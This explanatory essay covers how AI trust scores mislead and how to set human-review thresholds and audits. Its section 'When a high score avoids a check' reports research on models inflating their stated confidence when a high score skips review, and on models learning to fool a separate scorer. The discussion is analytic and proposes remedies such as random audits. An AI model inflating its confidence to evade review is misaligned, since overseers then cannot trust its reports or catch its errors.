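A trust score can mislead even when the software computes it correctly. The recorded right answers may contain mistakes, today's documents may differ from the ones engineers used to test the score, or a good average may hide a group of documents on which the model does badly. A score for correctness also leaves out how serious an error would be. And if a high score lets an output skip review, developers who reward a model for skipping review also reward it for inflating the score.

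### Wrong reference answers

Goh and Mueller corrected wrong reference answers after finding a substantial number of them in every public test set for data extraction that they reviewed. Many apparent errors by language models were really mistakes in the reference answers.

| Text | Reference answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A message asks for work back before an examination on 18/01/1960 | Date of birth: 18/01/1960 | It is the date of an exam |
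| A lease lasts five years from dates in October and November 2012 | End date: "five years" | A length of time isn't a date |
| A five-year lease from 1 January 2009 ends in December 2014 according to the contract, and in December 2013 according to its official registration | End date: 31 December 2014 | Five years from the start is the end of 2013 |
| One sentence mentions Louisiana and Oklahoma, another mentions Texas | The first two are "geopolitical entities", Texas is a "location" | Places of the same kind have different labels |

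Suppose a model reads the message correctly, returning 18/01/1960 as an ordinary date with a confidence of .95 and leaving the date of birth empty. The reference wrongly lists the date as the date of birth, so the software marks both fields as errors. The Brier penalty for the date rises from .0025 to .9025, and its question-answer trust falls from .95 to .05. The whole document counts as wrong even if the model got all 56 fields right.

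A few wrong reference answers can make a good trust score look mediocre. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 fields right and its trust score ranks every right field above every wrong one, the score's AUROC is 1. If the reference is wrong for 20 of the right fields, chosen at random, the evaluator counts 70 errors instead of 50. The 20 false errors rank no lower than other correct fields on average, so the measured AUROC is $(50 \times 1 + 20 \times .5)/70$, or .86.

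Mistakes in the reference answers can also make a bad score look good. Suppose 100 totals each have a confidence of .95, but only 90 are right. If the clerk misses half the errors, the clerk records 95 totals as correct, and the overconfident score appears perfectly calibrated.

Goh and Mueller found the mistakes through error analysis with language models and manual inspection. In the financial set, they also merged the two labels for places and dropped five vague or overlapping fields, because relabelling can't resolve ambiguity in the instructions. A department that rechecks only the cases where the model and the reference disagree will miss those where both are wrong in the same way. Having a second clerk re-enter a random sample of the apparent matches can catch some of these.

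### New scanners and new hospitals

Even a perfect set of reference answers describes only past cases, and conditions can change. Pathology laboratories can test the effect of one such change by scanning the same tissue slide on two machines. Any difference in the model's output then comes from the scanning, not from the patient. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a controlled study of this kind. Calibration shifted with the scanner even when AUC, which measures ranking, stayed largely stable. Larger models, and models trained on more images, were not reliably more robust.

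A scanner that makes stains look darker might raise a model's trust score for every slide. The slides would stay in the same order, but an output with a score of .80 might now have only a 60% chance of being correct. A laboratory that monitored only the ranking would miss the change, and a fixed threshold of .80 would let through more errors than before.

Changing the scanner can also reduce accuracy. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested software that finds dividing cells, using 200 breast cancer cases and four scanners. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was .683 when models were trained and tested on images from the same scanner, and .325 when they were trained on one scanner and tested on another. A standard measure of how much two sets of images differ did not reflect this drop, so a warning based on such a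 measure might not appear.

Pathologists now often use foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides for many purposes. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that these models still suffer from scanner bias. Explanations don't offer an independent check, because the heatmaps that show which parts of a slide influenced a prediction are often also sensitive to the scanner, stain and institution (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*).

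Moving a model to another hospital usually changes several things at once. The chest X-ray and retina collections in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) differ in scanner, patient population and disease prevalence. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tests two of these changes, slide appearance and the mix of cancer grades.

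A change in the mix of cases is enough to spoil calibration. Suppose cancerous slides look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones, but the share of slides with cancer falls from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. If a slide had a probability $p$ of cancer at the old hospital, its probability $p'$ at the new one follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If 20% of slides at the old hospital had cancer and 5% at the new one do, the formula lowers a probability of .80 to .46. More than half of the slides that the model labels as cancer with a confidence of .80 are therefore healthy at the new hospital. The formula doesn't change the ranking of the slides.

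When only the mix has changed and the hospital knows the new share, it can use this formula to correct the scores without new labels. A new scanner is harder to correct for. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* proposes further training on images of the same tissue from several scanners and stains. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, instead use other regions of the same slide to estimate how the scanner has shifted the model's internal representation of the image. This brought representations from different scanners 16% to 39% closer together. Their "calibration" means aligning representations, which doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. A hospital would still need to compare the model's confidence on images from its new scanner with confirmed diagnoses.

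### Averages that hide groups

A high score can also mislead when conditions haven't changed. Suppose a model gives every invoice total a confidence of .80. Half the invoices are typed and half are handwritten, and the model reads 95% of the typed totals correctly but 65% of the handwritten ones. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. A department that accepts every total above .75 would accept all the handwritten ones, which account for seven of every eight errors.

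*Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates the harm from this as the grouping loss, the extra penalty for giving the same score to cases with different chances of being right. Under the Brier rule, the grouping loss is the average squared difference between the calibrated score and the true chance. In the example, both groups are .15 away from .80, so the grouping loss is $.15^2 = .0225$. Giving typed invoices .95 and handwritten ones .65, instead of .80 for both, would improve the Brier score by this amount, from .16 to .1375.

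With real data, nobody knows each case's true chance, so the method in *Beyond calibration* gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss. A high bound is a reason to reject a model, but a low one doesn't prove that the model has no hidden groups. Tests on image and language models found large differences between groups even after recalibration. For ConvNeXt, an image network, the grouping loss was larger than the loss from miscalibration.

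*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models' confidences. It examined user-defined groups and groups found by a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the answers to separate overconfident cases from underconfident ones. The tree is useful because the model's weak spots may not match any category a person would think to check.

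### Trust scores by demographic group

*Insights into Fairness through Trust* averages question-answer trust over groups of people. It tests a model that predicts whether credit-card holders will default, using data on 30,000 clients in Taiwan. The model was 70.9% accurate and had a NetTrustScore of .618. Average trust was similar for men and women, but it was 2% lower for clients with a high-school education than for those who had been to graduate school, and 3.6% lower for clients aged 50 or over than for those in their twenties.

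The paper reasonably treats the gaps as possible signs of bias that need investigation, but a gap in trust doesn't show what is wrong. Suppose the model is right 73% of the time for one group, with a confidence of .73 on every answer, and 69% of the time for another, with a confidence of .69 on every answer. It is perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet average trust is .606 for the first and .572 for the second. A gap of about this size could therefore come entirely from a difference in accuracy.

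The model is not overconfident on average, although the paper also concludes that it is "quite overconfident" because average trust was .734 for right answers but only .335 for wrong ones. Those averages mean that confidence averaged .734 for right answers and .665 for wrong ones. Mean confidence was therefore .714 overall, almost the same as the accuracy of .709. The model may still be overconfident for some groups.

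Similar average trust for men and women doesn't establish fairness either. The averages could match even if the model wrongly predicted default more often for women and repayment more often for men. A lender would learn more from each group's accuracy, mean confidence and number of errors of each kind. It could then recalibrate the scores separately for each group if it had enough checked cases. Small groups can look bad by chance, as Boruah's tests on steel showed.

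### The cost of an error

Suppose the model reads two invoice totals, £50 and £50,000, each with an accurate confidence of .95. If an error would lose the whole amount, accepting the totals unchecked costs an average of £2.50 for the small one and £2,500 for the large one. If a check costs £5, the clerk should check only the large one, even though the scores are identical. The department therefore needs to know the amount at stake as well as the trust score to decide which totals to check.

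The score also covers only the question the model was asked. The model's total can match the scan exactly even if the invoice is forged or the department has already paid it. Comparing the model's answer with the clerk's entry won't reveal the problem, because both record only what is on the invoice, not whether the department owes the money. Finding these cases takes separate checks, such as a search for duplicate invoices.

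### Does a trustworthy model need calibrated scores?

In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy decisions. They call a model trustworthy for a class of tasks if no other model could bring a higher expected benefit on any of them. Their argument covers tasks where the best decision is to act when the model's confidence is above a threshold the user can choose. They prove that a model is trustworthy for these tasks if it ranks all cases in order of their true probabilities, even if its confidences are wrong. For example, halving every confidence changes no decision if the user also halves the threshold.

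Vashistha and Farahi compared three classifiers on 400 simulated datasets of 15,000 cases each. One gives the true probabilities, one gives wrong probabilities but ranks the cases correctly, and one is calibrated but ranks cases badly. With the best threshold for each, the classifier with the wrong probabilities gave about as much benefit as the one with the true probabilities, and the calibrated one gave less. Calibration error and the Brier score could both still lead an evaluator to prefer the calibrated classifier. NetTrustScore rated the classifier with the wrong probabilities above the one with the true probabilities, even though no classifier can beat the true probabilities. They recommend comparing models by AUROC instead.

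They are right that calibration is not sufficient, as the constant score of .80 shows. Their argument that calibration is unnecessary also holds for the class of tasks they define, but many uses of trust scores fall outside that class or need more information than the argument suggests.

Finding the right threshold requires cases with known outcomes from current conditions. The pathology laboratory could keep using a model whose ranking still held after the change of scanner, but only if it chose a new threshold for the new scanner. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the laboratory could calculate the threshold from how harmful each kind of error is.

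This is harder when costs vary from case to case, as Vashistha and Farahi's framework allows, because the threshold then varies too. In the invoice example, the clerk should accept a total if its probability of being right is above $1 - 5/L$, where $L$ is the possible loss in pounds. The threshold is .90 for the £50 invoice and .9999 for the £50,000 one. If the software halves every confidence, the right thresholds become .45 and .49995. To find the right threshold for every amount, the department would have to calibrate the scores by working out which probability each one stands for.

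Other uses involve no threshold but need accurate confidences. A manager might add up the chances of error to estimate how many mistakes remain among 1,000 accepted totals. With accurate confidences of .95, the estimate is 50, but halving those confidences would raise it to 525. Accuracy also matters when someone multiplies the probabilities of several steps to estimate the chance that all of them are right, or tells a clerk that an output is "95% likely" to be correct.

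AUROC is also an imperfect substitute for the ranking in the theorem. It averages over all thresholds, and real models rarely rank every case by its true probability. A model with a higher AUROC can therefore be worse at the threshold a department uses.

### When a high score avoids a check

In many systems, a model reports its confidence and proceeds without human review if that confidence is high enough. If developers also reward the model for finishing tasks without review, overstating its confidence can increase its reward, so training can favour inflated reports even without any intention to deceive.

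Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse a model that receives both kinds of reward. Suppose an output has a true probability $p$ of being right, the model reports $r$, and the software approves any report at or above a bar $b$. The model pays a Brier penalty for inaccurate reports and gains $g$ from approval. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the report, its average payoff is

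$$-(r-p)^2 + \begin{cases} g & \text{if } r \ge b \\ 0 & \text{if } r < b \end{cases}$$

An honest report $p$ below the bar $b$ scores 0, and one raised to the bar scores $g - (b-p)^2$, where $g$ is the approval bonus. Inflating the report therefore gives a higher score whenever $(b-p)^2$ is less than $g$. The Brier rule is proper by itself, but it is no longer proper once the bonus is added.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study what an overseer can do about this. In their running example, $g$ is .09 and an output is worth approving only if its probability of success is at least .40. If the overseer set the approval threshold at .40, the model would inflate any probability above .10, and the overseer would approve many outputs that should have been rejected. The solution is to raise the threshold to .70.

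| True probability | Penalty for reporting .70 | Gain from approval | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .16 | .09 | .30 | no |
| .40 | .09 | .09 | .30 higher or honest (a tie) | either |
| .55 | .0225 | .09 | .70 | yes |
| .70 | 0 | .09 | .70 | yes |
| .80 | not needed | .09 | .80 | yes |

The overseer now approves the same outputs it would approve if it knew the true probabilities, so the inflation doesn't make its decisions worse. But every probability between .40 and .70 appears as .70, so anyone who reads .70 as a 70% chance of success will be too optimistic. No later correction can recover the original values.

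Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict arises from the overseer's own goal. If the chance of approval rose linearly with the report, then under the Brier penalty all reports would shift up by the same amount, except near the ends of the scale, and the overseer could subtract that amount. But such a rule approves some bad outputs and rejects some good ones. Separating good from bad requires a sharper rule, which makes reports of different probabilities indistinguishable. Honest reporting is optimal only if the chance of approval does not depend on the report, in which case the score plays no part in the decision.

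### What the inflation results assume

The mathematics assumes that the model has access to its true probability of success, or that training leads it to report as if it did, and that the overseer doesn't know this probability. It also assumes that the overseer fixes the rule in advance and knows $g$, the model's gain from approval. This gain has an upper limit, which is $(1-.40)^2 = .36$ in the example. If $g$ were .49, the model would report 1 for any probability above .30, and even an approval threshold of 1 would admit outputs that aren't worth approving.

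Another assumption is that every report is eventually scored against the outcome. This often fails because outputs are accepted automatically to avoid checking them. Without a check there is no penalty, so inflation becomes more attractive. A department could keep the average penalty the same by checking a random quarter of the accepted outputs and counting each penalty four times.

Lovén, Do and colleagues also define calibration more strictly than usual, requiring each report to equal the true probability of success on that task. Under the usual definition, a model that reported its average success rate for every task would count as calibrated, like the constant score of .80 for typed and handwritten invoices. The software would then approve everything if that average was above the bar.

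Checking outcomes can reveal inflated trust scores, but small inflation takes many cases to detect. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. By the paper's bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of .10 with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, and about 2,400 are enough for an inflation of .05.

### Evidence and remedies

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with Qwen 2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They sampled up to 32 answers per task and used token probabilities as the confidence. Software then selected the answer with the best combination of Brier penalty and approval bonus. With 32 answers and the largest bonus, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a threshold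 of .70, 66% of the selected confidences fell between .70 and .80, compared with 19% without selection. The pattern held for two other model families.

This experiment confirms that the formula works as predicted when software applies it directly. The researchers added the bonus to the rule that selected the answers, and that rule also had access to the correct answers. They did not train a model on the combined reward, so the experiment is weaker evidence about deployed models.

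A model's reputation may limit the inflation. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a theoretical study, models an agent that decides how confident to appear over two rounds. Appearing confident wins it the task in the first round, but a failure lowers the user's trust in the second. Even so, honest reporting isn't an equilibrium. If the user hands over the task only when the agent signals high confidence, any misreporting by the agent overstates its confidence. For some levels of initial trust, the user hands over the task even though every strategic agent signals high confidence.

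Lovén and colleagues suggest two ways to keep reports truthful. An overseer can enforce truthful reporting and pass doubtful tasks to a competent person, but this assumes the overseer can block false reports. Alternatively, a separate model can produce the score and be rewarded only for accuracy. This removes the incentive to inflate the score, but the second model must have as much information about the chance of success as the first. Small errors in its scores have little effect on the Brier penalty, but they put some outputs on the wrong side of the threshold.

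A separate scorer can also mislead if developers train the first model to get high scores from it. The first model may then learn to produce answers that the scorer rates highly even when they are wrong. A department can guard against this by keeping the scorer's ratings out of the first model's training and by checking a random sample of outputs, including those with the highest scores.

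## How do trust scores decide which outputs people review?

Suppose an accounts department has a calibrated trust score for every invoice total. It still has to decide how low a score must be before a clerk opens the scan. The threshold depends on what a review and a missed error each cost, how reliable the clerk is, and how many reviews the department can do in a day.

### The cost threshold

Let $s$ be the chance that an output is correct, $c_{\text{rev}}$ the cost of reviewing it and $c_{\text{mis}}$ the cost of missing an error. Assume for now that the reviewer catches every error and leaves correct outputs alone. Accepting the output then costs $(1-s)\,c_{\text{mis}}$ on average, and reviewing it costs $c_{\text{rev}}$. Reviewing is cheaper when

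$$(1-s)\,c_{\text{mis}} > c_{\text{rev}}, \quad\text{or}\quad s < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{rev}}}{c_{\text{mis}}}$$

For the £50 invoice in the previous section, a £5 check gives a cost ratio of .10 and a threshold of .90. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, the threshold drops to .36. An output with a 50% chance of being wrong should then go through unchecked, because accepting it costs 50% as much as an error on average, while reviewing it costs 64% as much.

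The department can use the same costs to judge its reviews afterwards. If $n$ reviews catch $k$ errors, they save $k\,c_{\text{mis}}$ and cost $n\,c_{\text{rev}}$. They save more than they cost only if the share of reviewed outputs that were wrong, $k/n$, is above the cost ratio $c_{\text{rev}}/c_{\text{mis}}$.

A firm that can't estimate the cost of an error can instead limit the share of outputs left wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tried this on six kinds of financial document work with a limit of 1%, choosing a confidence threshold on half of the cases and testing it on the other half. When models had to cite sources and state a confidence, people still had to review 49% of the output, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Choosing the threshold with hindsight would have cut the reviews to 40%, so a firm that tests a threshold on the cases used to choose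 it will underestimate the work. When models stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of the output.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss some errors and spoil some correct outputs. Suppose a reviewer catches a share $d$ of errors and wrongly changes a share $f$ of correct outputs, and that a spoiled output costs as much as a missed error. With $r$ for the cost ratio, a review is worthwhile when $(1-s)d - sf > r$, which gives

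$$s < \frac{d-r}{d+f}$$

| Reviewer | Threshold at a cost ratio of .10 | Threshold at a cost ratio of .64 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | .90 | .36 |
| Catches 80% | .88 | .20 |
| Catches 80%, spoils 5% of correct outputs | .82 | .19 |
| Catches 60% | .83 | never review |

A less reliable reviewer should see fewer outputs, since each review achieves less. Reviewers can also be worse at some kinds of case than others. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes a training method, learning to defer, that takes this into account. The training penalty counts the model's mistake if the model answers and the person's mistake if it passes the case on. The model can therefore learn to keep a case that people would handle worse than it would. The method needs a record of people's answers as well as the correct ones.

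A review can also be long or short. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which $V$ minutes of work find an existing error with probability $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find one. If a missed error costs $c$ minutes of later work and a found one takes $R$ minutes to fix, the best checking time for an output with error probability $q$ is

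$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}, \qquad q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and dealing with a missed one takes 600, $q^{\dagger}$ is 0.85%. An output with a 10% chance of error should get about 12 minutes of checking, one with a 2% chance about 4 minutes, and one with a chance below 0.85% none. In the first two cases, the chance that an error remains after checking is 0.85%, so a better model saves time without reducing the number of missed errors. This result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it no longer held with other curves. Anything that shows the clerk where to look, such as Goh and Mueller's scores for individual fields, reduces $\kappa$.

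### Review quotas

Many departments have a fixed number of reviewers. If every error costs the same, the clerk should check as many of the lowest-scoring totals as she has time for. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that only the order of the scores matters when the number of reviews is fixed. But a cost threshold needs calibrated scores, because some outputs that need review will score above the threshold if the scores are overconfident.

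Scores also need to be calibrated under a quota when the amounts at stake differ. Suppose the clerk has time to check one more invoice and must choose between a £50 total with a .40 chance of being right and a £500 total with a .95 chance. The expected losses are £30 and £25, so she should check the smaller invoice. If the scores were overconfident, say .90 and .98, their order would be the same, but the expected losses would appear to be £5 and £10, and she would wrongly check the larger invoice.

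Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for language models' answers to maths problems: the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the output of a classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it made that judgement. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on school maths, the two scores had similar AUROCs (.873 for the "yes" probability and .858 for the classifier). But when reviewers could check only 5% of answers, they would find 40% of the errors using the classifier and 31% using the "yes" probability. A department should therefore compare scores at the percentage of answers its reviewers can check.

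They also give a formula for the error rate among unreviewed outputs. If a share $\pi$ of all outputs is wrong, and reviewing a share $b$ catches a share $R$ of the errors, that rate is

$$\pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

For Gemma 3, which got 6.1% of the school problems wrong, reviewing 5% of the answers, chosen by the classifier, caught 49% of the errors and left 3.3% of the unreviewed answers wrong. Llama 3.1 got 49.4% of a harder set wrong, so even a perfect ranking could catch only $.05/.494$, or 10.1%, of the errors in a 5% review. The classifier reached that limit, yet 47% of the unreviewed answers were still wrong. Since a better score can't help, a model that bad needs more reviewers or a replacement.

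Sorting by the chance of error can also send reviewers to mistakes they can't fix. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead rank answers by review value, which is the chance of error multiplied by how fixable and how serious the error seems, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them deliberately made wrong, with capacity to review 144. Almost all the answers that each ranking selected were wrong. About 102 of those picked by review value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those picked by chance of error alone. But ranking by review value left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The test also gave no credit for withholding an answer that a reviewer recognised as wrong but couldn't correct, though withholding it would often protect the user.

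Staffing and workload also vary over time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms often remove posts that score above a fixed upper limit, keep those below a fixed lower limit and review the rest. With fixed limits, a surge of borderline posts causes long delays and a quiet spell leaves reviewers idle. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post to review if the expected harm of leaving the decision to software exceeds the delay the review would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so as the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected harm to be reviewed.

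### A learned score for content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the company Zefr, presents a trust score for moderation decisions and compares the cost of using it with that of simpler scores. In the system, a language model decides whether a text or video belongs to a category such as hate or violence. It answers with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the category's definition is inconclusive. Software then collects three kinds of signal.

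| Signal | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy over the five likeliest tokens, plus similar figures for the four valid digits only |
| Stated confidence | A number from 0 to 100 and one of five bands, from very low to very high |
| Stated reason for doubt | Whether the answer was 2 or 3 |

Bachar and colleagues also asked the model to write out its reasoning, but this raised its confidence without improving calibration, so they left those signals out of the results.

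A second model, a ridge regression, learns from past decisions to predict whether the first was correct. With $x_i$ for the signals of decision $i$ and $z_i$ equal to 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, training finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(z_i - w^{\top}x_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small, which helps because many of the signals overlap. Another step converts the predictions to probabilities. In the video data, only 10% to 20% of decisions were wrong, so the researchers discarded many correct ones to balance the training data. This can make the estimated chance of being correct too low for ordinary traffic, so a company that uses a cost threshold would need to recalibrate.

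The team used two datasets. One, from OpenAI, has 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for three categories: death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. The test sets had about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong, and about 300 video decisions, 45 of them wrong. The team used nine older language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3.

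On texts, the learned score had a higher AUROC than each of three simple token-probability scores for all seven models. The gain was large for GPT-4o mini (.935, against .836 for the best simple score) and negligible for GPT-4o (.906 against .905). On videos, the learned score ranked errors better for only three of nine models. It did clearly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (.683 against .752).

The reported savings are larger. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the learned score had a published cost of $38 with 148 reviews. The best simple score cost $132 with 331 reviews, and accepting every output cost $127. On videos, the learned score cost between $22 and $47, depending on the model, compared with $42 for accepting every output.

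### Checking the cost formula

These dollar figures come from a formula that counts each caught error twice. With $m$ for missed errors, $k$ for caught errors and $u$ for correct outputs sent to review, the formula is

$$C = c_{\text{mis}}\,m + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{mis}})\,k + c_{\text{rev}}\,u$$

The actual cost is $c_{\text{mis}}\,m + c_{\text{rev}}(k+u)$, the cost of missed errors plus the cost of reviews. The formula also subtracts $c_{\text{mis}}$ for every caught error. That subtraction would make sense when calculating savings compared with accepting every output, but that calculation wouldn't include a cost for missed errors, which are accepted either way.

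The double counting changes the threshold. Under the formula, accepting an output costs $(1-s)\,c_{\text{mis}}$ and reviewing it costs $c_{\text{rev}} - (1-s)\,c_{\text{mis}}$, so review looks cheaper when

$$2(1-s)\,c_{\text{mis}} > c_{\text{rev}}$$

Bachar and colleagues set the cost ratio at about .64, which gives a threshold of .68 instead of .36. They searched thresholds between .35 and .70 and report that the best was always near .50. The gap between .50 and .68 suggests the scores were not well calibrated, possibly because of the discarded training cases.

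The published F1 scores and review counts imply that reviews caught 105 of GPT-4o mini's 150 errors. If 150 errors cost $127, one error costs about 85 cents and one review about 54 cents. The 148 reviews then cost $80 and the 45 missed errors cost $38, for a total of $118. The table shows the same calculation for the five models whose published figures are consistent with one another.

| Model | Reviews | Errors caught | Share of reviewed outputs that were wrong | Reported cost | Recalculated cost |
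|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 148 | 105 | 71% | $38 | $118 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 162 | 108 | 67% | $41 | $123 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 212 | 123 | 58% | $45 | $138 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 238 | 119 | 50% | $69 | $155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 227 | 111 | 49% | $77 | $156 |

Accepting everything would have cost $127, so review saved a few dollars for two models and lost money for the other three. For those three, fewer than 64% of the reviewed outputs were wrong. The best simple scores cost $160 to $207, so the learned score still improved on them. But reviews were so expensive in this study that a lower threshold and far fewer reviews would probably have been better.

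The paper's test of other cost ratios doesn't resolve the problem. For GPT-4o mini, it lists costs of 78, 38 and 178 at ratios of .40, .64 and .90. A higher ratio means more expensive reviews, so at a fixed threshold the cost cannot fall from 78 to 38. The 38 also repeats the dollar amount from the main results.

### Missing evidence and unclear policy

The digits 2 and 3 stand for different reasons the model is unsure. Answer 2 is for missing or ambiguous evidence, such as a video with no transcript or a blurred frame, and Bachar and colleagues propose sending these cases to senior reviewers. Answer 3 is for cases the rules don't settle, perhaps because the guidelines don't cover them or because regions define a category differently. For these, the researchers propose updating the policy or labelling new examples to retrain the model.

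The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A clerk who can't read a total because the scan is cut off needs a better scan, while one who doesn't know whether "total" includes a deposit needs a rule. Without that rule, different clerks will settle the same question differently. Sending every case of missing evidence to a senior reviewer may not be the best choice, since an expert can't supply a missing transcript.

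Removing these signals from the learned score raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models, although those costs were calculated with the same faulty formula. The study didn't test whether the model gave the right reason for its doubt. The model chose 2 or 3 in fewer than 5% of cases, so most of its errors came with no explanation.

### An earlier system from 2022

*Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* describes an earlier way to combine trust scores with human feedback. The system classified deliberately corrupted pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. It flagged a picture when the model's confidence was between .65 and .95 but the nearest-neighbour trust score was below 1, meaning that the picture was closer to another class than to the predicted one. In each of 20 rounds, a person labelled 15 flagged pictures, and the software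 added slanted copies of them to the training data and retrained the model.

The researchers used NetTrustScore only to measure the result, not to choose the pictures, because computing it requires the correct answers. Accuracy and NetTrustScore both rose more than when a person labelled 15 random pictures per round. But the random version added no slanted copies, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of pictures. The system also treated every prediction with a confidence above .95 as trustworthy, so nobody reviewed its most confident errors.

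### Auditing the high scores

If people review only low-scoring outputs, their reviews can't show how often high-scoring outputs are wrong. Suppose the accounts department processes 10,000 totals a month, reviews the 1,000 with the lowest scores and accepts the other 9,000. If 1% of the accepted totals are wrong, that is 90 errors, but the review records will contain none of them. The records would look the same if 5% were wrong. Recalibrating the score on the reviewed totals wouldn't help, because none of them had a high score.

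The remedy is to check a random sample of the accepted outputs. The table shows what an audit of 300 of them would find if the clerk recognised every error.

| True error rate | Average number of errors found | Range in about 95% of audits | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0 to 6 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 15 | 8 to 22 | about 1 in 5 million |

The chance of finding no errors is $.99^{300}$ in the first row and $.95^{300}$ in the second, so an audit of 300 outputs separates a 1% error rate from a 5% rate quite reliably. If the audit finds no errors, the department can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, as Lijo notes, to show that an error rate is below some level, a reviewer must audit about 3 divided by that level outputs and find no errors, so a limit of .1% would need about 3,000. A clerk who misses a fifth of errors would find 2.4 on average in an audit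 of 300 at a true rate of 1%, and none 9% of the time.

Smaller audits can still detect serious problems. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 90 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one error. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of research done by AI in which auditors can choose most of their cases. It recommends picking some at random so that results are comparable over time. Auditors can also draw a separate random sample from each group, such as typed and handwritten invoices, so that a small group isn't missed.

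### Using the audit results

Audits also supply ground truth for outputs that would otherwise have none, but the department has to weight the results. Suppose the 1,000 low-scored totals contain 200 errors, and an audit of 300 of the 9,000 accepted totals finds 3 more. Each audited total represents 30 accepted ones, so the estimate is 90 errors among the 9,000 and 290 overall, a rate of 2.9%. Pooling the checked totals without weights would give 203 errors in 1,300, or 15.6%. The estimate of 90 is rough, because 3 errors in 300 is consistent with about 20 to 260 errors in the 9,000.

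Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weighting to adjust the review threshold automatically. Their method reviews every output that scores below a threshold $\tau$ and checks each of the others with a small probability $\gamma$. The aim is to keep the share of errors that nobody reviews near a target $\alpha$. Whenever a check finds an error, the threshold changes by

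$$\eta\,\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that this output had of being checked and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Take a target of .10, a spot-check probability of .05 and $\eta = .01$. An error found below the threshold has $\pi = 1$ and lowers the threshold by .001. An error found in a spot check has $\pi = .05$ and raises it by .17, because it stands for about 20 errors among the high scores, of which 19 went unseen.

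Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of unreviewed errors differs from the target by at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$, where $n$ is the expected total number of errors. With these settings and 10,000 errors, the bound is .012. With only 100 errors, it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound holds however good or bad the score is, though a poor score leads to more reviews. A version that also recalibrates the score from the audit results needed fewer reviews in most of their tests. When they used it to screen language models' answers to harmful requests, the share of unreviewed errors was close to the target on one test set and slightly above it on another.

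The method assumes that reviewers are always right. If the clerk catches only 80% of errors, whatever their score, the threshold stays the same, because she misses the same share of errors above and below it. But with a target of 10%, 28% of all errors would get through, because she would also miss a fifth of the errors in the outputs she reviews.

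## What do people do with a score they are shown?

The formulas for review thresholds assume that a reviewer catches a fixed share of errors, but that share can depend on the score she sees. The clerk may approve a total after a glance if her screen shows a confidence of .95, but read the scan twice if it shows .55. In experiments, people have learned to correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low when they were told immediately whether each output was right. Many reviewers never get this feedback. Several studies also found that showing people a confidence score did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

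### Appropriate reliance

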